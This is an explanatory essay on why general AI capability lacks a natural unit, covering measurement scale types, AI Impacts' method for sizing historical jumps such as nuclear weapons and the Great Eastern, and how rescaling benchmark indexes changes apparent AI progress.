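# Measuring jumps in general AI capability without a natural unit

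## Why general AI capability has no natural unit

The general capability of an AI system is how well it handles intellectual tasks of all kinds, as opposed to one task such as chess or translation. Researchers who study AI progress want to know how fast this capability grows and whether it ever jumps, meaning that a single new system lands far above where earlier progress would have put it. Answering either question requires a numerical scale for comparing AI systems, but general capability has no such scale, unlike physical technologies.

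Jumps in the land speed record are easy to compare because speed is measured in miles per hour. According to the FIA, the governing body of world motorsport, Malcolm Campbell reached 301 mph in 1935, Richard Noble 633 mph in 1983 and Andy Green 763 mph in 1997. Noble therefore went slightly more than twice as fast as Campbell, Green added about 130 mph to Noble's speed, and the gain from 1935 to 1983 was about two and a half times the gain from 1983 to 1997. Explosives can be compared in a similar way, by the mass of TNT that would do the same job as one kilogram of the explosive. Chemical explosives had reached about 2 on this measure by 1945, and the first nuclear weapons reached around 4,500. *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, a case study by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, puts that jump at roughly seven thousand years of progress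 at the earlier rate.

Suppose one AI model correctly answers 60% of the questions on a science exam and its successor correctly answers 80%. Most people would agree that the successor is more capable, at least at science exams. But nobody can say that it is a third more capable, or that this improvement was as large as the previous one, without deciding what counts as an equal amount of improvement.

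Only counts and probabilities have a natural unit in the technical sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* traces to the psychologist S. S. Stevens. Miles and kilograms are conventions, just as exam points are. This is harmless for miles, because switching to kilometers multiplies every speed by the same number and leaves every ratio unchanged. But two equally reasonable measures of AI capability can rank two improvements differently by size.

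### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales into four types by how freely one can change the numbers without losing information. Three of these types are relevant to capability, and the fourth, which uses numbers only as labels, like those on football shirts, is not.

An **ordinal scale** gives only the order of the things it ranks. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest), placing one mineral above another if the first can scratch the second. Quartz, at 7, is therefore harder than calcite, at 3. But the scale doesn't show that the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 8 to 9, because any other set of increasing numbers would record the scratch tests just as well.

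Even averages can be misleading on such a scale. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On Measurement Scales*, compares two groups of minerals with hardness 2, 3, 4 and 3, 3, 3, which both average 3. Replacing each number *n* with 2ⁿ keeps the minerals in the same order but changes the averages to 9.3 and 8. The groups were equally hard on average only because of the numbers chosen.

An **interval scale** has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the ratio changes in Fahrenheit, where the same two temperatures are 68 and 50.

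A **ratio scale** has equal steps and a true zero. Length is measured on one, so a four-meter plank is twice as long as a two-meter plank in any unit. Percentage growth and doubling times also need a ratio scale, and Stevens held that logarithms are proper only on ratio scales. A claim that capability "doubles every year" therefore assumes that capability is measured on a ratio scale.

Stevens classed measures of human intelligence as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval ones. Psychologists routinely averaged ordinal scores, often with fruitful results, and he saw little point in banning this, though he warned that the averages are in error to the extent that the steps are unequal. Larroulet Philippi argues that the division between ordinal and interval scales is too coarse. A researcher may know that the steps on a scale are unequal but also that no step is three times as large as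 any other. That is less than an interval scale requires, but it rules out the most extreme rescalings, so some conclusions that a strict reading would forbid become safe. This is probably the case for most AI tests, since the people who write them usually have some idea of which questions are harder, and roughly by how much.

### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems or photographs to label, and the score is usually the percentage a system gets right.

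This percentage is a sound count of correct answers, since 80 right answers are exactly twice 40, but it is harder to interpret as a measure of capability. Suppose a mathematics benchmark has 100 questions: 40 in basic arithmetic, 20 in school algebra, 20 that require original proofs and 20 that no current system can answer. Model A answers only the arithmetic questions and scores 40%. Model B also answers the algebra questions and scores 60%. Model C answers all of these and the proof questions, and scores 80%. B's gain over A and C's gain over B are both 20 points, but the first comes from school algebra and the second from original proofs.

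This mix of questions is also arbitrary. If the designers swap ten of the unanswerable questions for ten more in algebra, the scores become 40%, 70% and 90%, and the first gain is now larger. If they swap them for ten more proofs instead, the scores become 40%, 60% and 90%, and the second gain is larger. The models and their order stay the same, but the distances between their scores depend on which questions the designers chose.

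Percentage scores are also hard to interpret at the ends of the scale. Random guessing on four-option questions scores about 25%, so a system with no ability still scores well above zero. A model that answers every question correctly may be capable of more than the test can measure. Equal gains in score also remove different shares of the errors. A rise from 40% to 60% removes a third of them, and a rise from 60% to 80% removes half of those that remain.

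### Jumps, changes of pace and exponential growth

Sudden, accelerating and exponential progress have different shapes, though people use the words about AI as if they meant much the same. The following invented series show these shapes.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 38 | 40 | 42 | 44 |
| Change of pace | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 22 | 28 | 34 | 40 |
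| Steady exponential growth | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 | 1,280 |

A jump, or discontinuity, is a single advance that puts a measure well above its past trend. In the first series, the trend of 2 units a year implied a value of 18 in year 5, but the actual value was 38. AI Impacts expresses the size of a jump as the number of years the extra progress would have taken at the old rate. Here, the extra 20 units would have taken ten years. Afterwards the old rate resumes.

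A change of pace, or acceleration, is a lasting change in the slope. Growth in the second series rises from 2 units a year to 6 and stays there. No single value is surprising (year 5 is 22, against an expected 18), but by year 8 the series has nearly caught up with the one that jumped, so someone who saw only the first and last years could hardly tell the two apart.

Steady exponential growth is neither. The yearly gain in the third series rises from 10 units to 640, and each gain is the largest so far, but the value doubles every year. Anyone who had noticed the doubling would have predicted the rest of the row.

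Real records mix these shapes. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*, the pace rose from 1.8 mph a year just before 1964 to 164 mph a year through 1965, soon after jet-powered cars entered the contest. No record is more than ten years ahead of a single straight line drawn through the whole history, but four are 12 to 25 years ahead if the history is divided into several straight stretches. So even with a unit like miles per hour, someone has to judge what the trend was.

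The distinction matters for a well-known scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and so produce better AI systems, faster each time. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* does not count this feedback loop as a discontinuity in the strict sense, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. From the outside, though, it might look much like one.

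All of this assumes a scale on which distances are meaningful. We need at least an interval scale to compare differences, and so to tell a jump from a change of pace, and we need a ratio scale to speak of doubling. If the numbers in the table were only ordinal, the three rows would hold the same information, because an order-preserving rescaling could turn any row into any other. Each row would show only that there were eight systems, each better than the one before.

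### Why the question arose

People are interested in jumps because they worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. If AGI arrived in a large jump, whoever built it might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and a great deal might depend on the single moment when it was deployed. With smaller steps, rivals would have systems nearly as good and the rest of the world would have more warning. The likelihood of a jump therefore affects how much effort to put into preparing for one.

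There are several arguments that AGI is especially likely to involve a large jump in progress. One is that intelligence may rest on a single simple algorithm, whose discovery would bring most of the progress at once. AI Impacts was not convinced by this or the other arguments it reviewed, but it called the question open. It replied to the single-algorithm argument that people have invented many simple things before, and large jumps have still been rare. That reply depends on large jumps actually being rare, and at the time AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress.

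The fuller search for historical cases is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2021). It aimed to learn how common large jumps are in measures of technological progress, and whether anything predicts where they occur, to get a starting estimate for AI. The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions and examined 38 trends. They found ten events that produced a robust jump of more than a century of progress in at least one trend, and 53 that produced smaller or less robust jumps. They called a jump robust if a researcher judged that the new value clearly broke with a well-formed trend, rather than landing above a doubtful trend line. Grace (2020), one of the investigators, lists the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern* and the first transatlantic telegraph among the ten.

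The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so their count doesn't measure how common jumps are in technology generally. They offer their figures as a loose upper bound. Grace also considers much of the data somewhat unreliable, and expects more work to change many details but not the broad outline.

For AI, what the trends measured may matter more than the total number of jumps. Most of the trends track one physical quantity, such as building height, bridge span or the speed of an Atlantic crossing. AI Impacts classed 24 of the 38 trends as "features", meaning desirable characteristics that fall far short of the activity's whole purpose. The 16 features of usable products account for 73 of the 88 jumps of more than ten years (one event can break several trends, so there are more jumps than events). The six trends that roughly track how well a product does its job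 had two such jumps in total, both under a century. General capability looks more like how well a product does its job than like the length of a bridge, which leaves only those six trends as the closest precedent.

Two of the 38 trends concern AI itself, and each tracks a single skill. One is the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other is the error rate in a contest for labeling photographs, for which the researchers had only two years of earlier results. Neither trend had a jump equal to more than ten years of progress.

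Having a sound physical unit does not settle what to measure. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists eight possible measures for the cotton gin, from cotton cleaned per worker per day to the number of injuries. Nuclear weapons were far ahead of earlier explosives in energy per kilogram, but may have brought no progress in energy per dollar. By AI Impacts' rough figures, an early atomic bomb cost $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, excluding development, while a ton of TNT cost $10,500. Historians can disagree about which measure matters more and still agree on what a kilogram and a dollar are. For AI, neither the quantity to measure nor the spacing of the scale is settled.

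### Substitutes for a unit

Researchers have proposed several ways to fill the gap.

- A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) of the research organization Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number for each model.
- A time horizon is the length of task, in the time that a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.
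- An Elo rating, which comes from chess, places systems by the results of contests between them, so that the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins.
- Effective compute is the amount of computation that went into training a model, adjusted for better methods by asking how much an older method would have needed for the same result.
- Economic measures put capability in terms of money or of the human labor that AI systems replace.

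## How the size of a jump is calculated for physical records

To express a jump in years of progress, researchers have to pick a measure, collect its history and decide what trend it was following. AI Impacts settled on a standard procedure in 2019, after several people had worked on its case studies for years using slightly different methods.

### The procedure

The researchers begin by choosing a metric, a specific quantity to follow over time. When the first telegraph cable crossed the Atlantic in 1858, a 98-word message took 16 hours to send, while a ship took more than a week. AI Impacts puts the cable 2,085 years ahead of the earlier trend for messages of 140 characters. But a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship, so a metric for long messages might have shown no jump. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that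 progress may be steadiest on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for small improvements there.

Next, the researchers keep only the values that beat the previous record. They use figures they are confident of, so they enter a record somewhere between 10 and 12 as 10. If they know only that an advance came between 2010 and 2015, they date it to 2015.

They then judge whether the records before the new one rose in a straight line, by the same amount each year, or exponentially, by the same percentage each year. They use the average rate between the first and last records of that trend. They don't fit a line through all the points, so once they have chosen the trend, the records in between don't affect the answer.

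Finally, they divide the new progress by this rate and subtract the years that actually passed. Call the first record in the trend x₀, the last one before the new record x₁ and the new record x₂, with dates t₀, t₁ and t₂. For a linear trend:

- jump = (x₂ − x₁) / r − (t₂ − t₁), where r = (x₁ − x₀) / (t₁ − t₀)

For an exponential trend, logarithms take the place of differences:

- jump = ln(x₂ / x₁) / g − (t₂ − t₁), where g = ln(x₁ / x₀) / (t₁ − t₀)

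AI Impacts gives an example with a linear trend of 2 units a year. The last record was 600 units, and five years later a new development reaches 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the trend rate, but they took only 5 years, so the jump is 95 years. If the trend had started at 500 units, 50 years before it reached 600, the records would also fit exponential growth of about 0.37% a year, under which the jump would be 74 years.

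Because of the subtraction, a measure that stays flat for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress overnight has only returned to its trend, so the size of its jump is zero.

Both formulas give the same answer in feet and in meters because the unit cancels. The linear formula needs only an interval scale, but the exponential one needs a ratio scale.

AI Impacts reports a jump only if it amounts to at least ten years of progress. It classes jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and jumps of 100 years or more as large.

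### Measures that start from zero

Neither formula works for a quantity that had always been zero. AI Impacts gives the example of the number of Xootr scooters in the world, which presumably went from zero to one on the first day of production. The earlier rate of progress was zero, and dividing by it would make the jump infinitely large. Any new product breaks some trend in this way, so AI Impacts leaves such cases out.

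Defining the activity more broadly can turn one of these cases into an ordinary jump. Nobody had flown nonstop across the Atlantic before 1919, so the speed of nonstop transatlantic flights has no earlier trend. But ships had long made the crossing, and the fastest liners had reached about 26 knots, so the speed of the fastest crossing by any means does have one. AI Impacts puts the first nonstop flight, at 106 knots, 351 years ahead of that trend.

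### Four physical cases

**Nuclear weapons.** The jump of about seven thousand years in TNT equivalent per kilogram comes from the exponential formula. The record grew by about 0.11% a year, from about 0.5 for gunpowder in the year 800 to 1.85 for hexanitrobenzene in 1942. At that rate, reaching the 4,500 of the 1945 "Fat Man" bomb would have taken about 6,800 years, and subtracting the three years since 1942 makes almost no difference. AI Impacts notes that this modestly understates the jump, because the 4,500 counts the weight of the whole bomb, while the earlier figures count only the explosive material. Progress stayed fast afterwards. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) puts the best explosive of 1960 at 5 million times the potency of TNT.

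The *Great Eastern*, a British passenger steamship of 1858, measured 22,990 tons by the builder's formula of the time, which estimated cargo capacity from a ship's length and width. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) had no long series for ships in general, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships as a stand-in. Their record tonnage rose from 1,522 in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855. The largest ship of any kind at about that date was only around 4% bigger. Since the record for all ships can never have been below the navy's, it cannot have grown much faster. On an exponential trend, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead in tonnage and 407 years ahead in displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside.

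The ship's length was less extraordinary. At 211 meters, it was not quite twice as long as its predecessors. *Discontinuous Progress*, an independent study by Nuño Sempere, puts the jump at about 40 years, but Sempere used a different method, so his figure is only roughly comparable.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* lists the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt at 62.5 meters in 2650 BC. The series before it has only two points, 5 meters in about 10,000 BC and 13 meters in about 4000 BC. At the exponential rate between those points, the climb from 13 to 62.5 meters would have taken about 9,860 years. It took 1,350, so the jump is about 8,500 years, which AI Impacts rounds to 9,000.

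The 13-meter figure is the height of the Anu Ziggurat in Mesopotamia, and it is doubtful. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* notes that the ziggurat seems to have had a temple on top that was about as tall as the ziggurat itself. Counting the temple would double the height to 26 meters and cut the jump to roughly 1,800 years. The jump would still be large, but its size depends heavily on one uncertain measurement.

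The land speed record has jumps of more than ten years only if its history is divided into several trends, because the pace of progress changed sharply in the 1960s. An extra 20 mph represents 11 years of progress at the earlier rate of 1.8 mph a year, but about six weeks at the later rate of 164 mph a year. The new records also came so close together that none was far above the long-run average. The first jet-powered car in the series was not a jump, whether the history is treated as one trend or several. AI Impacts attributes the 12-year and 13-year jumps near the start of the fast period to later jet cars, and considers the change of pace the more basic event.

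### Choosing the trend

By default, AI Impacts treats a series as linear if it doesn't curve upward, leans toward exponential if the shape is ambiguous, and considers other curves only when the series is very clearly something else. Leaning toward exponential is cautious because each year's predicted gain is larger than the last, so the same records always produce a smaller jump than they would with a linear trend.

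Whether a jump counts as large can depend on whether past progress is treated as a straight line or an exponential. Superconductors are materials that conduct electricity without resistance below a certain temperature, and the metric is the highest temperature at which any known material does so. It rose from about 4 kelvin in 1911 to 35 kelvin in 1986, and a new ceramic reached 93 kelvin in 1987. The straight-line formula gives a jump of 140 years, and AI Impacts counts it as large. The exponential formula gives only 33 years.

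Ship sizes were growing faster than exponentially. AI Impacts found that a hyperbola also fitted the navy's tonnage well. On this curve, growth accelerates until size becomes infinite at a finite date, here about 1869. The navy's tonnage has eleven jumps of more than ten years when measured against the usual trends, but none against the hyperbola. Using a hyperbola also reduces the *Great Eastern*'s lead over the trend from 416 years to 11.

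However, the ship appeared 11 years before the date at which the curve goes to infinity, so no ship appearing then, however large, could have been more than 11 years early. The small figure is therefore poor evidence that the *Great Eastern* was ordinary. More than forty years passed before another ship exceeded its length or gross tonnage.

The size of a jump can depend even more on where the trend starts than on the trend's shape. The Eiffel Tower reached 300 meters in 1889, beating the Washington Monument's 169.3 meters of 1884. For the tallest structures ever built, the earlier trend starts in 10,000 BC and averages 1.4 centimeters a year. This puts the tower about 9,450 years ahead of the trend, which AI Impacts rounds to 10,000. But several medieval spires had been lost by the 19th century, so the tallest structure still standing was often shorter than the all-time record. AI Impacts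 also tracked the tallest freestanding structure at each date, and those records rose by 2.2 meters a year from 1874 to 1884. Measured against that trend, the tower was 54 years ahead.

Researchers also have to decide when a faster trend has begun. AI Impacts generally recognizes a faster trend at its third data point, so after a single jump it measures the next record against the old, slower rate. A lasting speedup can therefore show up as two jumps in a row. This is why the Meidum Pyramid, built only 40 years after the Pyramid of Djoser and 29 meters taller, counts as a jump of about a thousand years.

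AI Impacts uses the label "robust" to filter out such cases. It argues that a departure from the best-guess trend is less surprising if the trend is noisy, short, sparse or inconsistent, so the jump has to be larger to stand out. The Meidum pyramid failed this test because it was unclear what to expect after Djoser's. Columbus's second voyage, nominally a 1,465-year jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings, also failed because the earlier trend was too short. The Eiffel Tower's 54-year jump passed but its 9,450-year jump failed, so a jump of more years is not always a stronger case.

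Grace judged only 20 of the 88 jumps of at least ten years to be robust, including 14 of the 39 large ones. Grace would not be surprised if closer checking changed one or two of the ten events behind those 14 jumps, but would be surprised if it added or removed more than three.

The thresholds are the same for every series, though ten years is a large part of the history of land speed records and a tiny part of the history of tall structures. The data on book production have one point every fifty or hundred years. AI Impacts remarks that, with gaps this wide, an occasional value a century ahead of the curve is not very surprising.

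The table below shows some of these cases under different trends. The linear figures for nuclear weapons and the *Great Eastern*, and the exponential figure for the superconductor, come from putting the same data into the other formula.

| Record | Unit | Earlier trend | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | TNT equivalent per kg | Exponential | 6,800 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | TNT equivalent per kg | Linear | 3,800,000 |
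| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Tons | Linear | 1,790 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Tons | Exponential | 416 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Tons | Hyperbolic | 11 |
| Eiffel Tower, 1889 | Meters | Linear from 10,000 BC, tallest ever | 9,450 |
| Eiffel Tower, 1889 | Meters | Linear from 1874, tallest standing | 54 |
| Superconductor, 1987 | Kelvin | Linear | 140 |
| Superconductor, 1987 | Kelvin | Exponential | 33 |

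The tower's height and the ship's capacity can be measured in physical units, but someone still has to choose the trend to compare them with, and that choice can change the size of a jump by a factor of a hundred or more. The nuclear weapons result depends least on this choice. AI Impacts also tried an exponential trend without the early gunpowder figure, and the jump was still more than three thousand years. The other three jumps are large on one trend and moderate on another.

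## What changes when a capability scale is stretched or compressed

The spacing of an AI capability index's scale is as much a choice as the trend. The designers could have stretched or compressed the top of the scale without changing the order of the models. Some of these changes don't affect the size of a jump, but others can turn half a year of progress into half a century of progress.

### One series on four scales

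Suppose an index of AI capability stands at 10, 20, 30 and 40 in four successive years, then at 80 in the fifth. The earlier trend is a steady 10 points a year, so the last rise of 40 points equals four years of progress at that rate. It happened in one year, so the jump is three years of extra progress.

If the designers multiply every value by 5 and add 100, the series becomes 150, 200, 250, 300 and 500. The last rise is now 200 points and the trend is now 50 points a year, so the jump is still three years. Multiplying enlarges the rise and the trend by the same factor, and adding 100 doesn't change the differences between values.

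Taking logarithms does change the answer. In base 2, the series becomes roughly 3.3, 4.3, 4.9, 5.3 and 6.3. The index rises two units between year 1 and year 4, then one more unit in the final year. That last unit would have taken a year and a half at the earlier average rate. The jump shrinks to half a year of extra progress because logarithms compress the high end of the scale, where the jump happened.

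Stretching the high end has the opposite effect. If each value *x* becomes 2 to the power of *x*/10, the series is 2, 4, 8, 16 and 256. The average earlier rate is about 4.7 units a year. The last rise of 240 units would take about 51 years at that rate, so the jump is about 50 years.

| Scale | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Jump with a linear trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original index | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 80 | 3 years |
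| Multiplied by 5, plus 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 500 | 3 years |
| Logarithm (base 2) | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 0.5 years |
| 2 to the power of *x*/10 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 256 | 50 years |

The series 2, 4, 8, 16 doubles every year, so a straight line describes it poorly, and AI Impacts' rule would be to fit an exponential. Going from 16 to 256 takes four doublings, or four years of progress at that rate, but it took one year, so the jump is again three years. The result is the same because the exponential fit undoes the stretching. Similarly, fitting an exponential to the original index gives a jump of half a year, as fitting a straight line to its logarithms does.

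Choosing the shape of a trend and choosing a scale are therefore one choice made twice. Call the original trend f(t), the rescaling g and the new record x₂. If the trend reaches the new record at some date t*, the rescaled trend reaches the rescaled record at that same date:

- if f(t*) = x₂, then g(f(t*)) = g(x₂)

In the example, t* is year 8 on every scale, as long as the researcher rescales the trend line along with the data. It changes only if the researcher instead fits a new straight line to the rescaled data.

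Even with a standard rule for picking the trend, the size of a jump depends on the scale. Under AI Impacts' rule, the jump is three years on both the original index and the stretched scale, but only half a year on the logarithms, because they curve downward and the rule fits a straight line to them. Exponential trends also need a true zero, so adding 100 to every value of the original index raises the jump over an exponential trend from 0.5 to 2.1 years.

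### Why a smooth curve proves little

Any frontier can be a straight line on a suitable scale. Replacing annual records of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 80 with their dates, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and filling in the values between them evenly, removes the jump but keeps the systems in the same order. Rescaling can also enlarge the jump. Moving only the last value, from 80 to 1,000, puts the last system 95 years ahead of the earlier trend.

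A scale can look reasonable and still come close to being built to fit its own data. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, considers an index that ranks the models. If a developer releases its best system in one go, the top rank goes up by one, but if it releases a hundred small upgrades on the way to the same system, the top rank goes up by a hundred. Such an index rises steadily whenever companies release improvements at a steady pace, however large or small those improvements are.

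Whether a line on a chart of AI progress is straight or sharply bent is not evidence of whether capability grew by equal amounts. A straight line can still be useful for forecasting. If researchers fix a scale in advance and new models' scores keep falling on the old line, the line has predicted those scores, even though equal steps on the scale may not be equal amounts of capability.

Rescaling is also limited because it has to apply to every system on the index. A rescaling that straightens the leading developer's record may leave a bend in a rival's. If the rival was two years behind the leader at one level and four years behind at a higher one, no rescaling can make both records straight with the same slope.

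### The rule for meaningful claims

Measurement theorists decide which claims depend on the choice of scale using a general rule that grew out of Stevens's work on scale types. As Hand explains in *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), Stevens argued that researchers should use only statistics that stay the same when they switch between legitimate scales, such as inches and centimeters.

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, extend this from statistics to any statement containing measured numbers. They call a statement meaningful if and only if no permitted rescaling changes whether it is true. "Meaningful" is a technical term here, since a clear statement can still fail this test.

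In their weather example, the claim that today's high is 1.10 times yesterday's fails the test because the ratio of the two temperatures is different in Fahrenheit and Celsius.

Ratios of differences stay the same when a scale is stretched or compressed uniformly. If the highs on three days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second. In Celsius the highs are 15.56, 26.11 and 37.22 degrees, and the ratio is still 0.95.

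A jump over a linear trend, measured in years, compares the latest rise with an earlier one. Shifting a scale or multiplying it by a positive constant preserves that comparison, so "the jump was three years" is meaningful on an interval scale, which permits only those changes. An ordinal scale also permits logarithms and powers. These can change both the size of the jump in years and the ratio of a later slope to an earlier one, so neither that statement nor the claim that progress sped up is meaningful there.

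The rule applies to whole statements and doesn't ban particular kinds of arithmetic. On an interval scale, it is meaningful to say that the average high temperature was greater in January than in February, even though calculating the averages requires addition. But it isn't meaningful to say that two days' highs add up to more than a third day's.

The rule can't settle which rescalings to permit for an AI index. Suppes and Zinnes point out that no meteorological experiment could show Fahrenheit to be right and Celsius wrong, so the choice between them is arbitrary. For AI, people disagree about whether any evidence could favor an index over its own logarithm.

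Suppes and Zinnes also describe how it would help if people could rank the gaps between items by size, as well as the items themselves. With only three items, this narrows down the values very little. If the first two values are 1 and 1.5, and we know only that the second gap is larger than the first, the third value could be any number above 2. But with twenty or more items, and no gap far larger or smaller than the rest, the order of the gaps nearly fixes the whole scale. Reliable judgments about which improvements in AI were larger could therefore produce something close to an interval scale, provided that people agreed on enough of them.

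### What survives: order, dates and lags

Some claims hold however the scale is stretched or compressed, even if the index is only ordinal. The order of the systems stays the same by definition. The date when any system first reached a given level also stays the same, because rescaling changes the level's number but not which systems reached it. Vaintrob (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, likewise considers benchmarks useful for rough rankings and tracking milestones, but very unreliable for judging whether progress is slowing or a new model was a major jump.

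The time lag between two developers is the difference between two such dates, so rescaling doesn't change it either. Suppose developer A produced the series above, and developer B reached 10, 20 and 30 in years 3, 4 and 5. B is two years behind A at each level. The level of 30 becomes 4.9 on the logarithmic scale and 8 on the stretched scale, but A still reached it in year 3 and B in year 5.

This works only for levels that both developers have reached. B has not reached A's latest score of 80, so estimating its lag at that level requires extending B's trend. A straight line on the original index puts B there in year 10, five years after A. A straight line on the logarithms gives a lag of 1.8 years, and one on the stretched scale gives 83 years. The estimates differ because an extrapolated date, unlike an observed one, depends on how far apart the scale places the levels.

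| Scale | Observed lag at the level of 30 | Extrapolated lag at the level of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Original index | 2 years | 5 years |
| Logarithm | 2 years | 1.8 years |
| 2 to the power of *x*/10 | 2 years | 83 years |

The size of a jump in years of progress is fragile, even though years are a good unit, because it is an extrapolated lag. It compares the real developer with an imaginary one who stayed on the old trend, and no one can observe when the imaginary developer would reach the new level.

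Estimating a date between two releases is much safer than estimating one beyond the last release. If B's next system scores 35, nobody knows exactly when A could have reached 35, because A went from 30 in year 3 to 40 in year 4. But the date must fall between those two releases, and the estimates on the three scales range from year 3.4 to year 3.5. Another option is to use the date when A first released a system scoring at least 35, which is year 4 on every scale.

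A two-year lag doesn't show how much more capable the leader is. The capability gap may be large if progress is fast and small if it is slow. Vaintrob notes that catching up also becomes meaningless once everyone has hit a benchmark's ceiling. Rescaling a measure in any way doesn't change the lag, but switching to another measure may. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, some models solve fewer of the easier problems than their rivals but more of the hardest ones, so which developer is behind depends on which problems one counts.

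### The precedent of school test scores

Economists faced the same problem when studying how the test score gap between black and white children in the United States changes during the first years of school. The scores rank children, but researchers usually treat them as if equal differences meant equal amounts of learning.

In an invented example, one child scores 20 on entering school and 50 three years later, while another goes from 10 to 35. The gap between them grows from 10 points to 15, but on a base-2 logarithmic scale it shrinks from 1 unit to about 0.5. The first child is ahead on both scales, but the second is catching up only on the logarithmic one.

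Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, tested how much this matters by applying different order-preserving rescalings to reading scores from two large American surveys. They followed the gap between Black and white children from the start of kindergarten through third grade. Plausible rescalings reversed the growth of the gap in one survey and, in the other, greatly reduced its growth in the early school years.

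In a follow-up paper, Bond and Lang concluded that the order of the scores alone puts almost no limit on how the gap might have changed. The same order is compatible with a small gap that shrinks after kindergarten and with a gap that starts at zero and then grows. They therefore tied the scores to an outcome outside the test, how much education children with those scores went on to get.

Tying scores to an outcome gives the scale a clear meaning, though a different outcome, such as income, might space the same scores differently. The same applies to a claim that one AI company is closing the gap with another, if the gap is measured in index points. The children's scores were probably also better supported by data. Lewis points out that a test of human ability may have hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of people, while the Epoch Capabilities Index uses about 50 benchmarks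 and 200 models, most of them tested on only a minority of the benchmarks.

### The case that capability has no good y-axis

Lewis's essay, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2026, applies this kind of criticism to all the main measures of AI progress. He argues that measuring capability takes two steps. A score has to reflect what is being tested, such as skill at answering mathematics questions, and that skill has to reflect what people care about, such as being good at mathematics.

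To rank two systems, both relationships need only hold roughly. To compare the size of two improvements, they have to be almost as exact as a physical law, which they sometimes are. A person who takes 20 seconds to run 100 meters is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because running speed is very nearly what we mean by "fast". But soccer skill has no natural scale like this. Zinedine Zidane was far better than a typical professional, but he didn't run ten times faster or kick the ball ten times harder.

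Lewis's main example compares two popular charts. Epoch's index rises roughly in a straight line, while the time horizons published by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, rise exponentially. The logarithm of a model's time horizon tracks its score on Epoch's index fairly well, so Lewis regards the charts as essentially one picture with different vertical axes, even though they suggest very different futures.

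Lewis then asks what would follow if capability really were proportional to time horizon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. The update added 426 minutes, so it would count as a greater advance than all progress in AI up to and including Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this absurd. He admits the example is a little unfair, since the estimates are uncertain and, on the 80% time horizon, the update is only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But on any measure that doubles at a steady rate, each doubling adds as much as everything before it.

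Vaintrob is more comfortable with time horizons because minutes are a real unit that nobody had to invent. Lewis has the stronger argument. Minutes are a natural unit for the length of a task, so a jump in minutes is a real jump in task length, but twice the task length is not necessarily twice the capability.

However, the Opus example shows that we know more than the order of the models, because Lewis needs some sense of how large the advances were to call the result absurd. He accepts that people can compare some gaps. Most can tell, for instance, that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do. But he thinks such judgments fail when the gaps are similar in size or the cases differ in kind, and that intervals are useful only if we know them almost exactly.

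That last requirement seems too strict, given Larroulet Philippi's point about scales with roughly known steps. Suppose we know only that, in the earlier series of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 80, no ten-point step is worth more than three times any other. The jump is then four months if the later steps are worth as little as possible, and 11 years if they are worth as much as possible. That range is wide, but it excludes the 50-year figure, and the new system is ahead of the trend throughout it. Rough knowledge of the spacing can therefore support the claim that there was a jump, even if it leaves its size uncertain.

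Lewis also considers whether AI might eventually get a proper scale, as temperature did. Early thermometers gave slightly different readings because mercury and alcohol expand differently, and scientists arrived at a better scale by improving their theories and instruments together. Measures of AI progress differ much more, with one leading measure rising in a roughly straight line and another rising exponentially. AI also has few fixed points for checking a scale, like the freezing and boiling points of water. In the meantime, Lewis recommends asking narrower questions. For example, someone worried about AI and cybersecurity could look at the number of incidents or the price of insurance.

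### Testing how much the scale matters

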